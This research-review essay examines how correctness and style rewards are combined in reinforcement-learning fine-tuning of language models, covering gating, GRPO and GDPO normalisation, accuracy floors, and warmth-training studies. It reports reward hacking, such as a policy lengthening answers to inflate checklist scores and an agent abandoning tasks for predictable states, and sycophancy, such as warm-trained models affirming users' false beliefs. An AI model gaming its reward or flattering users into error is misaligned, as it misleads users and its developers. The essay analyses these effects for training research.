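Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-to-Verification*, tested a hard gate by removing it. They trained models on fill-in-the-blank questions about agriculture, law and medicine. A right answer earned 6 points and a well-formed response up to 0.75. A judge model also checked the reasoning against yes-or-no criteria written for each question. The response earned up to 1 more point based on the share of criteria it met, but only if the answer was right. The table shows accuracy in percent for a 3-billion-parameter model on one test from each field.

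| Reward for reasoning | SeedBench (agriculture) | LawBench (law) | MedQA (medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated by the answer | 62.8 | 43.3 | 78.5 |
| None | 61.6 | 38.0 | 75.9 |
| Ungated | 53.4 | 35.1 | 72.2 |

The gated checklist performed better than no checklist, but the ungated one performed worse. Removing the gate lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 points, even though a right answer earned six times as much reward as a perfect checklist score, so every right answer outranked every equally well-formed wrong one with or without the gate. By the break-even rule, a checklist worth a sixth of a right answer can offset an accuracy loss of up to about 17 points, so the drop is well within what the plain sum allows.

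The ungated policy earned high checklist scores by writing long responses, which quickly grew longer. With the gate, the size of the answer reward hardly mattered, as values from 2 to 10 gave SeedBench scores between 62.0% and 63.2%. The checklist covers reasoning, which is closer to content than tone is, but a policy could exploit many style rubrics just as well by writing more.

Verma's comparisons are harder to use because he summarizes the results in words, without scores. With F1 as the only reward, the agent made far too many tool calls and collapsed, and he stopped the run at about step 600. Without the gate, the agent did worse and declined but didn't collapse, whereas his earlier ungated run did. He calls a version with a fixed gate the "worst of the structure ablations", though it's unclear how it could be worse than a run that collapsed. If "fixed" means the same factor at every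 F1 score, that version is just a plain sum with smaller weights.

He also tried removing single terms from the gated reward, but those runs are unfinished. The one without grounding ran out of memory at about step 618, the one without the tool-call penalty paused at about step 250, and the third hadn't started. So his results support gating in general but give little evidence about which gated terms are worth having.

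### Where a gate gives no signal

Verma warns that his gate worked because a fair share of rollouts had an F1 above zero. If almost every answer is wrong, the gate stays shut and the style term has no effect.

GRPO can learn from a gated style score only when a group has at least two right answers to compare. If the policy is right 5% of the time, only about 6% of groups of eight have two or more right answers, compared with about 96% if it is right half the time. When exactly one rollout in a group of eight is right, its advantage under a hard gate is +2.65 whether its style score is 0 or 1, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. If that answer is rude, training reinforces the rudeness along with the solution.

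Real training sets contain many questions like this. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CantoneseLLM v2*, ran a partly trained model on 13,225 training questions, eight times each, or four for programming. The model never solved 28.0% of them. Under a hard gate, the policy would learn nothing about style from those questions until it improved.

When every answer in a group is wrong, only the reward terms outside the gate can affect the advantages. *StructReward* gives its 0.10 for format whether or not the answer is right, so if all eight rollouts are wrong and some are badly formatted, format alone decides the advantages. Li and colleagues leave a group out of the update when its rewards are practically equal, but this doesn't exclude groups whose rollouts differ in format.

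Verma suggests doing supervised fine-tuning first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier questions. Another option is to leave one reward term ungated. In a programming experiment, Liu and colleagues gated the length reward on passing every test, then added an ungated reward for code that runs without errors. With GDPO, the added reward cut the share of faulty programs on one set of contest problems from 13.2% to 2.5%, but it also lowered pass rates across four sets by between 0.2 and 3.3 points.

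A gate also leaves the tone of wrong answers untrained. Users will see some of those answers, which may need more tact than right ones. Courtesy learned on right answers probably carries over to some extent. But the right answers come mostly from easier questions, so the policy gets less practice at explaining difficult material in a friendly way.

Refusals have the same problem. If "I don't know" counts as wrong, a considerate refusal and a brusque one both score 0. The correctness term should therefore count a justified refusal as correct. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, show one way to decide which refusals are justified. Their policy answers a question and adds "sure" or "unsure", and "unsure" counts as a refusal. A program groups ten rollouts by meaning, then rewards "sure" if at least five rollouts share the answer and "unsure"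 if fewer do. Ten rollouts can agree on the same mistake, so An and Xu add a separate reward for accuracy.

The reward for a refusal must be lower than the reward for a right answer, or the policy will refuse everything. If a justified refusal gets 0.3 and a right answer gets 1, the policy gains by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 30%. Applying the same style factor to both keeps the threshold at 30% only if both are equally easy to phrase well. If refusals average 0.9 on style and answers 0.4, with w = 0.3, the threshold rises to 34%, and the policy will decline some questions it should have tried to answer.

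### Gates that run the other way

The gate can also be reversed, so that a right answer earns nothing unless its form is acceptable. Cheng and colleagues wanted a model that reasons and answers in Cantonese, written in Traditional Chinese characters. Half of their basic score comes from the task and half from auxiliary measures such as the length of the reasoning. They multiply this score by a format check, which is 0 or 1, and by a factor for language and script.

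For a prompt that calls for Cantonese, the language part of that factor is 1 for Cantonese, 0.1 for Written Chinese (the Mandarin-based standard), and 0 for text mainly in the Latin alphabet. A right answer in Written Chinese with full marks on everything else scores 0.1, while a wrong answer in Cantonese with full auxiliary marks scores 0.5.

Cheng and colleagues chose this deliberately. If they had averaged language with the three auxiliary measures, it would have made up an eighth of the total, while a right answer makes up half. The policy could then have switched from Cantonese whenever another language made a right answer more likely. The correctness gate is justified in the same way, except that it keeps the policy from giving up correctness for style.

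The method worked as intended. In the smaller model, the language factor came close to 1 on every type of task except programming, where it levelled off at 0.76. The larger model's average on a Hong Kong benchmark rose from 64.2 to 73.2 during reinforcement learning, although part of that gain may come from following the test's answer format more reliably. Each stage was run only once per model size, so there is no additive version to compare. The *ReasonXL* models succeeded with a small additive weight, so a reversed gate isn't always necessary, at least when a model already reasons mostly in the right language.

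A reversed gate is justified when the wrong form makes the answer useless, or when the form is the main thing the developer is trying to teach. An and Xu add their other rewards only if the answer and the confidence statement are in the right tags and in the right order, because the scoring depends on those fields. Cantonese is an example of the second case, since many Cantonese speakers can read Written Chinese and would still find an answer in it useful. Tone rarely meets either condition, because a curt answer is still useful if it is right and few developers care more about charm than correctness.

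The form checker also has to be reliable, because each mistake now removes the whole reward. To allow for errors in their list of Simplified characters, Cheng and colleagues ignore a single match and penalize only when matches exceed 5% of the Chinese characters. A tone judge that wrongly failed 10% of right answers would act like a verifier with a 10% false-negative rate. The policy must also meet the requirement some of the time, or every rollout scores 0. Cheng and colleagues began with school arithmetic so that the model could learn the format and language before training on harder tasks.

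### Setting a floor under accuracy

All of these gates leave the developer choosing a weight and hoping that the resulting loss of accuracy is acceptable. Constrained training starts from the acceptable loss instead. The developer sets a minimum accuracy a, and training looks for the best style that respects it:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[S] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \ge a$$

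The usual method gives each rollout the reward S + λC, where the multiplier λ sets the price of a mistake. After each batch, the program measures accuracy, p̂, and adjusts the multiplier with a step size η:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(a - \hat{p})\right)$$

λ rises when accuracy is below the floor, so correctness counts for more, and falls when accuracy is above it, so style counts for more. At any moment this is a weighted sum with w = 1/λ, but the weight adjusts to accuracy during training.

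Suppose the floor is 0.78, η is 10, and λ starts at 3.33, which corresponds to w = 0.3. If accuracy drops to 0.70, each update adds 0.8 to λ. After ten such updates, λ is 11.3, equivalent to a style weight of 0.09. A 0.5 increase in the style score, which initially offset a 15-point loss of accuracy, now offsets a loss of only 4.4 points.

The idea came to language-model training from research on safe reinforcement learning. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximised helpfulness while holding expected harm below a limit with a multiplier of this kind. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied rewards made of several scores. Raising each score beyond a certain point makes the answers worse, so they used constraints to keep the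 scores from passing those points. That suggests setting a maximum for style as well as a minimum for accuracy, since a reply can be too warm. Neither paper tested tone against correctness, so the case for using the method here rests more on the mathematics than on direct evidence.

The accuracy floor raises several practical problems. It applies to accuracy as the verifier measures it, so the verifier's mistakes affect it. Measured accuracy is also noisy. With 512 independent answers and a true accuracy of 0.78, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, so the program should average over many batches before changing λ much. If the policy can't reach the floor, λ keeps growing until style has almost no effect on training. The policy can also meet an average floor even if its accuracy collapses on the hardest questions. A developer can prevent this by setting a separate floor and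 multiplier for each level of difficulty.

In GRPO, λ cancels just as w does when a group's rollouts are all right or all wrong, so a high multiplier can't limit the effect of style in those groups. Gating the style term as well would at least keep style from affecting training in the all-wrong groups.

The multiplier λ also doesn't always lead to the compromise the developer intended. The three invented policies from the discussion of weights were plain (accuracy 0.80, style 0.4), middle (0.74, 0.6) and polished (0.70, 0.9). With an accuracy floor of 0.74, the middle policy is the best single choice, but no fixed weight selects it, and adjusting λ only changes the weight. Training would tend to swing between plain and polished as λ moved around 5, or settle on a mixture of the two. A policy that was polished on 60% of prompts and plain on the rest would meet the floor with an average style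 score of 0.7. It would score better than the middle policy, but users would get an inconsistent assistant.

An easier way to apply a floor is to leave the reward alone and choose among saved checkpoints. The developer measures each checkpoint's accuracy and style on held-out questions, discards those below the floor, and keeps the one with the best style. This needs no multiplier and can select the middle policy if training happens to pass through it, but it can't steer training towards a good compromise. With many checkpoints, some will also clear the floor by luck, so the developer needs to retest the chosen one on fresh questions.

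## How a right answer can still be pushed down during the update

Weights, gates and floors shape the reward, but the update uses the advantage, which compares rollouts within a group. Even when the reward is carefully designed, this comparison can make a right answer less likely because the answer is blunt, sometimes as strongly with a tiny style weight as with a large one.

### Example A: four right answers

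Suppose a policy gives four correct answers to the same question. Three are friendly (S = 1), one is blunt (S = 0), and the style weight w is only 0.1. This example and Example B below use made-up scores and the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of rollouts.

The three friendly answers earn 1.1 each and the blunt one earns 1. With a mean of 1.075 and a standard deviation of 0.0433, GRPO gives the blunt answer an advantage of −1.73 and each friendly one +0.58. When correctness is the only reward, a wrong answer among three right ones also gets −1.73. The update therefore penalises bluntness in this group as heavily as an error, even though the developer valued style at a tenth of correctness.

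Any positive w gives the same result, because w cancels when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences in the style score. If a judge gave the friendly answers 0.81 and the blunt one 0.80, the advantages would still be +0.58 and −1.73, so noise of 0.01 in the judge's scores could cause full-sized updates. Groups with only right answers become common as the policy improves, making up about 43% of groups of eight at 90% accuracy.

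In groups that also contain wrong answers, the weight does have an effect. A right answer with style score s still gets a negative advantage if its reward falls below the group mean. If p is the share of right answers and s̄ is the group's average style score, that happens when

$$1 - p < w(\bar{s} - s)$$

Suppose seven of eight answers are right and six of those are friendly, while the other right answer and the wrong one are blunt. With w = 0.3, the left side is 0.125 and the right side is 0.225. The blunt right answer gets an advantage of −0.23, compared with +0.47 for the friendly ones and −2.58 for the wrong one. A hard gate would not change these values, because the wrong answer earned no style reward.

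### Does the weight really stop mattering?

Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, derive the same cancellation for a length penalty. They wanted mathematics models to stop rechecking answers already reached. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0, and a right one gets 1 minus β times the number of reasoning tokens written after the answer first appears. In a group where every answer is right, β drops out of the advantage. To avoid this, they train with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with both right and wrong answers.

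Yet their test with ordinary GRPO shows that the weight, β, still matters overall. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 250 steps at two values of β. The model trained at 0.0002 was 4.0% more accurate than the one trained at 0.0005, and its responses shrank by 4.4% less. The mixed groups probably account for the difference. The larger value may also have stopped right answers from always ranking above wrong ones, since at that value the formula scores a right answer below zero if it has more than 2,000 redundant tokens. Redundant stretches averaged about 1,400 tokens in the responses that Chang and colleagues sampled.

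Discarding the groups in which every answer is right would be an odd way to teach tone, because a developer can reward friendliness on those prompts with the least risk to accuracy. A policy that is 90% accurate would also lose 43% of its groups.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports a more dramatic case, in groups where every attempt fails. The policy controlled an agent in a text-based household simulation and earned 10 points for finishing a task, plus a small reward whenever its predictions of what it would see next became more accurate. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 for the prediction reward. All three runs ended with success rates of 1% or less, and the largest advantages stayed between about 7 and 9, with no trend across the tenfold range. The agents had settled into situations they could predict perfectly and had stopped completing tasks. When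 Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the success rate returned to its level in training without the prediction reward.

In the proof, the coefficient cancels only while the extra reward supplies most of the spread in rewards within the group. A penalty for invalid actions, also about 0.1 in size, contributed to that spread. The work is one researcher's preprint about agents, and its extra reward is for prediction rather than style. But the same algebra applies to a style term when every answer is wrong.

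### Normalising each term separately

NVIDIA's GDPO normalises each reward term within the group first, and only then applies the weights and adds the terms:

$$A_i = \frac{C_i - \mathrm{mean}(C)}{\mathrm{std}(C)} + w\,\frac{S_i - \mathrm{mean}(S)}{\mathrm{std}(S)}$$

A term contributes 0 if all the rollouts tie on it. Finally, the program normalizes A across the whole training batch by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues added this step so that advantages wouldn't grow with the number of terms, and they report that training occasionally failed to converge without it.

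In Example A, correctness now contributes nothing, and the style term for the blunt answer is 0.1 × −1.73 = −0.17 before the batch scaling. The weight works as intended because it comes after the division.

Batch scaling can reduce that protection. Suppose style varies in every group, independently of correctness, and a share m of the groups contain both right and wrong answers. The batch standard deviation is then √(m + w²). With w = 0.1, this is about 1 if every group is mixed, so the blunt answer still gets −0.17. Its value falls to −0.52 if only a tenth of the groups are mixed, and returns to −1.73 if none are. The weight therefore gives a developer who trains a strong policy on easy questions less control than the formula for A suggests.

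Liu and colleagues were motivated instead by the information lost when rewards are summed first. Suppose two rollouts are each scored on two pass-or-fail tests. If one rollout fails both, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it passes one test or both, while GDPO gives it twice as much for passing both. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove a general version for graded scores. Under ordinary GRPO, if the other rollouts stay fixed, a rollout's advantage depends only on the total of its scores.

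If the weights express how much a developer values each term, answers with the same total are equally good, and the update should treat them alike. GDPO doesn't always distinguish such answers either. Liu and colleagues describe three rollouts that score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on another, and write that GDPO would give them non-zero advantages, but with equal weights the advantages are all zero because the two normalised terms cancel.

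### Example B: a wrong answer comes out on top

Separate normalisation can also reverse an order that the plain sum gets right. In this example, two answers are right but blunt, one is wrong but polished, and one is wrong and blunt. The style weight is 0.9, and any weight below 1 keeps the reward for every right answer above the reward for every wrong one in the plain sum.

| Rollout | C | S | Plain sum | GRPO advantage | Per-term advantage | Per-term advantage with a gate |
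|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, blunt | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.65 | +0.48 | +1 |
| Right, blunt | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.65 | +0.48 | +1 |
| Wrong, polished | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | +0.42 | +0.56 | −1 |
| Wrong, blunt | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.72 | −1.52 | −1 |

GRPO on the plain sum ranks the right answers first but still reinforces the polished wrong answer. Per-term normalisation reinforces that wrong answer the most. Because only one rollout is polished, the style scores have a smaller standard deviation (0.433) than the correctness scores (0.5), so dividing each term by its standard deviation gives a difference in style more weight than an equal difference in correctness.

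With yes-or-no scores, a polished wrong answer gets a higher advantage than a blunt right one whenever w exceeds the ratio of the two standard deviations, std(S)/std(C). In the table, that ratio is 0.87. In a group of 16 where eight answers are right and the only polished answer is wrong, it is 0.48, so even a weight of 0.5 would rank the polished wrong answer above the blunt right ones. With graded scores, a trivial difference in style can have the same effect. Style scores of 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.50 give the same advantages as the 0, 0, 1 and 0 in the table.

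A correctness gate removes the inversion at any positive weight. If the style term rewards only right answers, a wrong answer can't outscore a right one on either term, so it can't get a higher advantage after normalisation. In Example B, no right answer is polished, so the gated style term is 0 for every answer and correctness alone sets the advantages. This may partly explain why the gated length reward worked better with GDPO than with GRPO in NVIDIA's mathematics experiments.

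A right answer can still get a negative advantage with the gate. In the earlier group of eight, GDPO with a gate gives the blunt right answer an advantage of −0.14 before batch scaling, not much better than GRPO's −0.23.

### NVIDIA's comparison with GRPO

The cleanest comparison is in tool calling, where the model must write a structured request for another program. Liu and colleagues trained on 4,000 examples for 100 steps, with four rollouts per question. One reward, from −3 to 3, scored the choice of tools and their settings, and a yes-or-no reward scored the format. The table gives results in percent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a public tool-use test, averaged over five training runs per method.

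| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3 | 0 |
| GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |

With a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO led GRPO by 1.7 points on accuracy and 0.6 on format. Some of the gain may come from rebalancing the two rewards, since the correctness reward has a range six times as wide as the format reward and GDPO puts them on the same scale. A GRPO run with a larger weight on format would show how much of the gain rebalancing alone explains.

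When GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation, the model learned almost as much about tools as it did with ordinary GRPO, but it never learned the format. This looks like the opposite of Wang's result, where the same change fixed training. A plausible explanation is that the division amplifies any small reward term that still varies when all the answers in a group score the same on the large one. In Wang's case that term was a distraction, but here it was the format that the developers wanted the model to learn.

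In theory, dropping the division would fix both examples. The blunt answer in Example A would get −0.075, a penalty that would shrink with the weight, and the order in Example B would stay right. However, the 0% result suggests that without the division, a small style term may be too weak to teach anything.

The next table shows accuracy in percent for the mathematics experiments with the plain length reward. Averages are over the same five tests as before.

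| Model | AIME, before | AIME, GRPO | AIME, GDPO | Average, before | Average, GRPO | Average, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 | 51.7 | 51.8 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 | 68.0 | 68.3 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 | 71.8 | 70.6 | 70.9 |

GDPO beat GRPO on AIME in all three models and left fewer answers over the limit, but every model still ended below its starting accuracy on that test. Across all 15 accuracy comparisons, GDPO was ahead in ten, tied in one and behind in four, and its average gains were well under a point for the two larger models, although Liu and colleagues write that it consistently outperforms GRPO.

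In the programming experiment with the gated length reward, the average pass rate over the four problem sets was 60.9% with GRPO and 63.4% with GDPO. When a reward for error-free code was added, the pass rates were nearly equal (61.9% and 62.0%), but GDPO produced shorter responses and fewer faulty programs.

### Tests by other groups

Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, trained models without reference answers. One reward was the share of rollouts that reached the same final answer, and the other was the model's own certainty about its tokens. Adding the two before normalising lowered accuracy, because the certainty term was on a much larger scale and dominated the updates by roughly a factor of ten. Normalising each term separately fixed this imbalance, but the policy still degenerated at around step 240 until the researchers penalised the tokens that were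 reducing its variety fastest. Neither reward measures correctness directly, and a developer who already scores C and S from 0 to 1 has less of a scale problem.

*LightningRL* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) rewards accuracy and speed in models that write several tokens at once. Training was noisier, slower and peaked lower when the reward terms were not normalised separately. But the method needed two further measures to protect accuracy. It discards prompts for which no rollout is right, since speed alone would then determine the update, and it adds a separate training term that raises the probability of every token in right answers, regardless of speed.

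The experiment most relevant to style is by Ye and colleagues, who trained models to caption images. A language model split each caption into single claims. Three rewards measured the share of claims that were true and useful, the share of the reference caption that the claims covered, and the clarity, fluency and coherence of the writing. Ye and colleagues normalised the three rewards separately and report better results than with ordinary GRPO. Their trained 3-billion-parameter model scored higher than the untrained one on correctness and completeness (50.8 against 43.3), usefulness for answering questions (75.0 against 70.0) and simulated preference votes (−3.8 against −34.0). The results show that content can improve when one of the rewards is for good writing, but they don't isolate the effect of the normalisation, because the gains come from the whole method, including the choice of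 rewards.

### Verma's four failed runs

Verma tried per-term normalisation on his search agent, normalising each of his five terms separately and then combining them, and calls it a dead end. He calls the method Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization and says it isn't NVIDIA's GDPO, although the central step, as he describes it, is the same.

None of the four versions beat his gated sum, but the evidence is limited. He lists the plain version as failed and the second as crashed or unstable, with no best score measured for either. The third ran out of memory at about step 213, and the fourth had learned nothing by about step 250. The missing scores and the memory failure make it hard to accept his claim that four consistent failures turn "this didn't work" into a finding about the approach.

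Verma blames correlation between the terms. An agent that searches well finds better support for its answers but also makes more tool calls, so he argues that the separately normalised terms contradict one another. But a plain sum contains the same conflict between support and tool calls. Dilution, which he also mentions, seems more likely. If correctness is one of five uncorrelated terms with the same spread and weight, it supplies only a fifth of the variation in the advantage. A developer with one small style term would face much less dilution than Verma did with four.

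### Comparing right answers only with one another

*DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of correct answers receiving negative advantages. In its illustration, three of six answers are correct, and a length penalty cuts their rewards from 1 to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The advantage of the longest correct answer falls from 1 to −0.17 (the match with the figure in Example A is a coincidence), so GRPO discourages a valid solution.

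The illustration uses an unusually strong penalty. Its numbers come from Arora and Zanette's formula with a weight of 1, whereas Li and colleagues used weights of 0.05 to 0.2 when they tested the formula as a baseline. At 0.2, the longest answer would still have an advantage of +0.86. At ordinary weights, the advantage changes sign mainly in groups where nearly every answer is right.

DRPO doesn't compute a shared advantage. It raises the likelihood of right answers and lowers that of wrong ones in two separate parts of the objective, and it limits how far each update can move the policy. The length reward enters only as a weight on the right answers. With a style score in its place, the weight of right answer i would be

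$$\omega_i = \frac{e^{S_i/\lambda}}{\mathrm{mean}_{\text{right}}\left(e^{S_j/\lambda}\right)}$$

where λ sets how much style counts, and a larger λ means less. In Example A with λ = 1, each friendly answer gets a weight of 1.19 and the blunt one gets 0.44. Wrong answers don't enter the calculation, and no right answer can get a negative weight.

A positive weight doesn't guarantee that an answer becomes more likely, because probabilities have to add up to 1. The objective pulls the policy towards a mix of right answers in which the blunt one has 0.44 times its former share. The blunt answer must lose probability if every answer to the prompt is already right, but if some are wrong, right answers can gain probability from them. In the ideal case where training can set each probability freely, this part of the objective makes a right answer more likely only if its weight exceeds the policy's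 accuracy on that prompt.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, DRPO cut the average response from 3,053 to 1,502 tokens and lost 2.6% in accuracy, while a method using the Arora and Zanette penalty went from 2,975 to 1,841 tokens and lost 7.1%. On grade-school problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DRPO used 77% fewer tokens and lost 1.1%. Li and colleagues fairly compared each method with its own version without a length reward, but DRPO also differs from the others in its basic objective, so the separate treatment of right answers may explain only part of its advantage. They say the method could use other preference rewards but leave that to future work.

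A cruder option is to keep GRPO and set any negative advantage of a right answer to 0. The limit on probabilities still applies, so in Example A the blunt answer would still lose probability to the friendly ones.

### Is it wrong to push a blunt answer down?

In Example A, the style term is meant to lower the blunt right answer relative to the better-put ones. All four answers are right, the developer prefers three of them, and no method can favour those three without taking probability from other answers. The problem is the size of the push, which does not depend on the weight and can result from a difference of 0.01 in a judge's score.

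The reply also holds up fairly well in the group of eight, where the wrong answer gets by far the largest negative advantage and most of the probability lost by the blunt right answer goes to friendly right answers. It fails in Example B, where a wrong answer gains more than the right ones.

Giving a correct answer a negative advantage is harder to justify when the penalty is for length than when it is for tone. The policy may need a long derivation to solve a hard problem, so discouraging long derivations can make it fail, but a correct answer rarely needs to be blunt. A tone penalty can still discourage good reasoning, because GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in the answer. If the penalized blunt rollout is the only one that checked its result, the policy becomes slightly less likely to check.

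A developer can watch for the harmful cases by logging two figures for each batch. One is the share of mixed groups in which a wrong answer has the highest advantage, which should be zero. The other is the average size of the advantages in all-right groups divided by their average size in mixed groups. If style has a weight of 0.1 and that ratio is close to 1, the weight isn't reducing style's effect in all-right groups.

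## How a style reward changes answers it was not aimed at

Training for style can change the content of a model's answers even if the correctness score doesn't depend on wording, the style score doesn't depend on facts, and every right answer outscores every wrong one. This is because both reward terms update the same network, and many of the parameters that make a reply warmer presumably also affect whether it corrects a user's mistake.

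Let J_C and J_S be the average correctness and style scores on the training prompts, and let K be accuracy on some other set of questions. With a plain weighted sum, a small step of size η moves the parameters by η(∇J_C + w∇J_S), which changes K by roughly

$$\Delta K \approx \eta\left(\nabla K\cdot\nabla J_C + w\,\nabla K\cdot\nabla J_S\right)$$

The second product is zero only if the parameter changes that improve style have no net effect on accuracy. Better scorers can't guarantee that, because it depends on the network. If the product is negative, the style term lowers accuracy. Correctness training can offset this drop on questions that resemble the training prompts, but on other questions the first product may be too close to zero to do so.

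For warmth, there is some reason to expect a negative product. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) point out that people soften hard truths and tell white lies to keep a relationship smooth. Warm wording and agreement should therefore often appear together in the human text that models learn from. Ibrahim et al. predicted that training a model to use warmer wording would also make it less accurate, especially when the right answer contradicts the user.

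Features of tone are also correlated with each other. In *HUMT DUMT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) scored model outputs for how much they sound like a particular person talking. This human-like tone correlated at 0.87 with social closeness, 0.45 with warmth and −0.80 with high status. GPT-2, an old language model, computed all of these scores from similar phrases, which may inflate the correlations. They also concern only tone, so they don't show that warm text is less accurate.

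### The Oxford warmth study

Ibrahim and colleagues tested their prediction on five models: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. They took 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 model replies, from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. They balanced the sample across six categories (factual, creative, technical, advice, refusals and other). They instructed GPT-4o to make each reply warmer without changing its meaning or factual accuracy, then trained the five models to imitate the rewrites. Warmth rose sharply over the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested the models as they were after the second pass.

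The tests covered trivia (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medical knowledge (MedQA) and conspiracy theories (Disinfo). Each supplied 500 questions except Disinfo, which has only 125. The models answered in free text, GPT-4o marked the answers, and human annotators checked a sample of its marks.

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Training them to be warm raised those rates by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), most models say that coughing can't prevent a heart attack, but a warm one might call it fascinating that coughing sometimes brings relief.

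Ibrahim and colleagues then added a sentence to each question, such as one expressing sadness or saying that a lot depended on the answer. In other versions the user also stated a wrong answer as their own belief. The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rates were than the originals', in percentage points.

| Added to the question | Extra errors in warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
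| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
| A relationship with the model | 6.6 |
| Admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness made no significant difference on their own, so sadness accounts for most of the effect of emotion. The last two rows come from comparisons about false beliefs, where the gap on plain questions was 6.8 points.

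The study used supervised fine-tuning, so it shows that training for style can reduce accuracy, but not that any weighting of rewards caused the loss. Its training had no term that penalised wrong answers, whereas reinforcement learning with a correctness term would at least penalise mistakes on its training prompts.

The rewrites may also have changed some facts. Ibrahim and colleagues compared 50 of them with the originals, but even if all 50 were faithful, a sample that small can't rule out errors in as many as 6% of the full set. If GPT-4o softened some corrections while rewriting, the models' errors came partly from the training data.

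### Seven points or thirty?

The paper's abstract reports that warm models had error rates 10 to 30 points higher than the originals, but none of the averages on plain questions reaches 10. The overall estimate is 7.4 points, and the highest average in any condition is 12.1. The abstract's range probably describes the worst combinations of model, test and added sentence, though the paper never shows how it was calculated. In a chart of three of the models, the axis for Qwen-32b extends to a loss of 25 points, so large individual effects are plausible.

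For a developer estimating how much this kind of training typically raises the error rate, 7 points is the better figure, or about 12 if users are likely to be upset or mistaken. Seven points is still a large increase when the original error rate is low. The average relative increase in errors was 60%.

### What the Oxford controls rule out

The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and on the mathematics problems of GSM8K, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. A developer who tracked accuracy only on general benchmarks like MMLU and GSM8K would have missed most of the damage.

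Ibrahim and colleagues leave open which features of a task bring out the errors, but a conversational format may be one. The four main tests asked for free-text replies to a user's message, and MedQA's exam cases were reworded as questions about "my brother" or another relative. A multiple-choice answer leaves little room for reassurance. But the tests also differ in subject and difficulty, so format may not be the whole explanation.

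Reply length explains little of the increase in errors after warm training. The warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. But after adjusting for length, warm training still added 7.0 points to the error rate.

The most informative control was to train three of the models (Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o) on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, which was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of them. Fine-tuning in general is therefore unlikely to explain the warm models' extra errors, at least for these three models. However, cold and warm replies may differ in more than warmth. A concise,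 direct reply has to commit to an answer, which could improve accuracy regardless of emotional tone.

The original models also made more errors when asked to be warm in a system prompt, the standing instructions given before a conversation. The increase was smaller and less consistent than with fine-tuning, though it reached 14 points for Qwen-32b when the user stated a false belief.

### A neutral control points the other way

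In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues challenged this explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They were responding to the 2025 preprint of the Oxford study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, which had trained only two models to be cold. Shi and colleagues built a larger ShareGPT set of 15,870 conversations and added a version with ChatGPT's replies unchanged. If warmth causes the damage, training on that version should do little harm.

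It did as much harm as the warm one. The table averages their results on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, in percent.

| Model | Before training | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3 | 62.0 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.3 | 61.7 | 61.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B version | 63.3 | 54.3 | 58.0 |

Across the three models, accuracy fell by 6.3 points with the original replies and 5.9 points with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to training on long conversations but testing on single questions.

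The two studies may both be right about the models they tested. Shi and colleagues used models of about 8 billion parameters, while the smallest model in Oxford's cold control had 32 billion. Both studies tested only one model in common, Llama-3.1-8B. Oxford never cold-trained it, and it was also the one whose MMLU score fell. Small models may lose accuracy from almost any fine-tuning on these conversations, while larger ones lose it mainly from the warm version. Running a neutral and a cold control on the same large model would test this.

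The tests differ too. Shi and colleagues used multiple choice for TruthfulQA and MedQA, a format in which the Oxford models showed little damage. Their sycophancy test could barely have detected an increase in sycophancy, because the untrained models already agreed with the user in more than 93% of cases.

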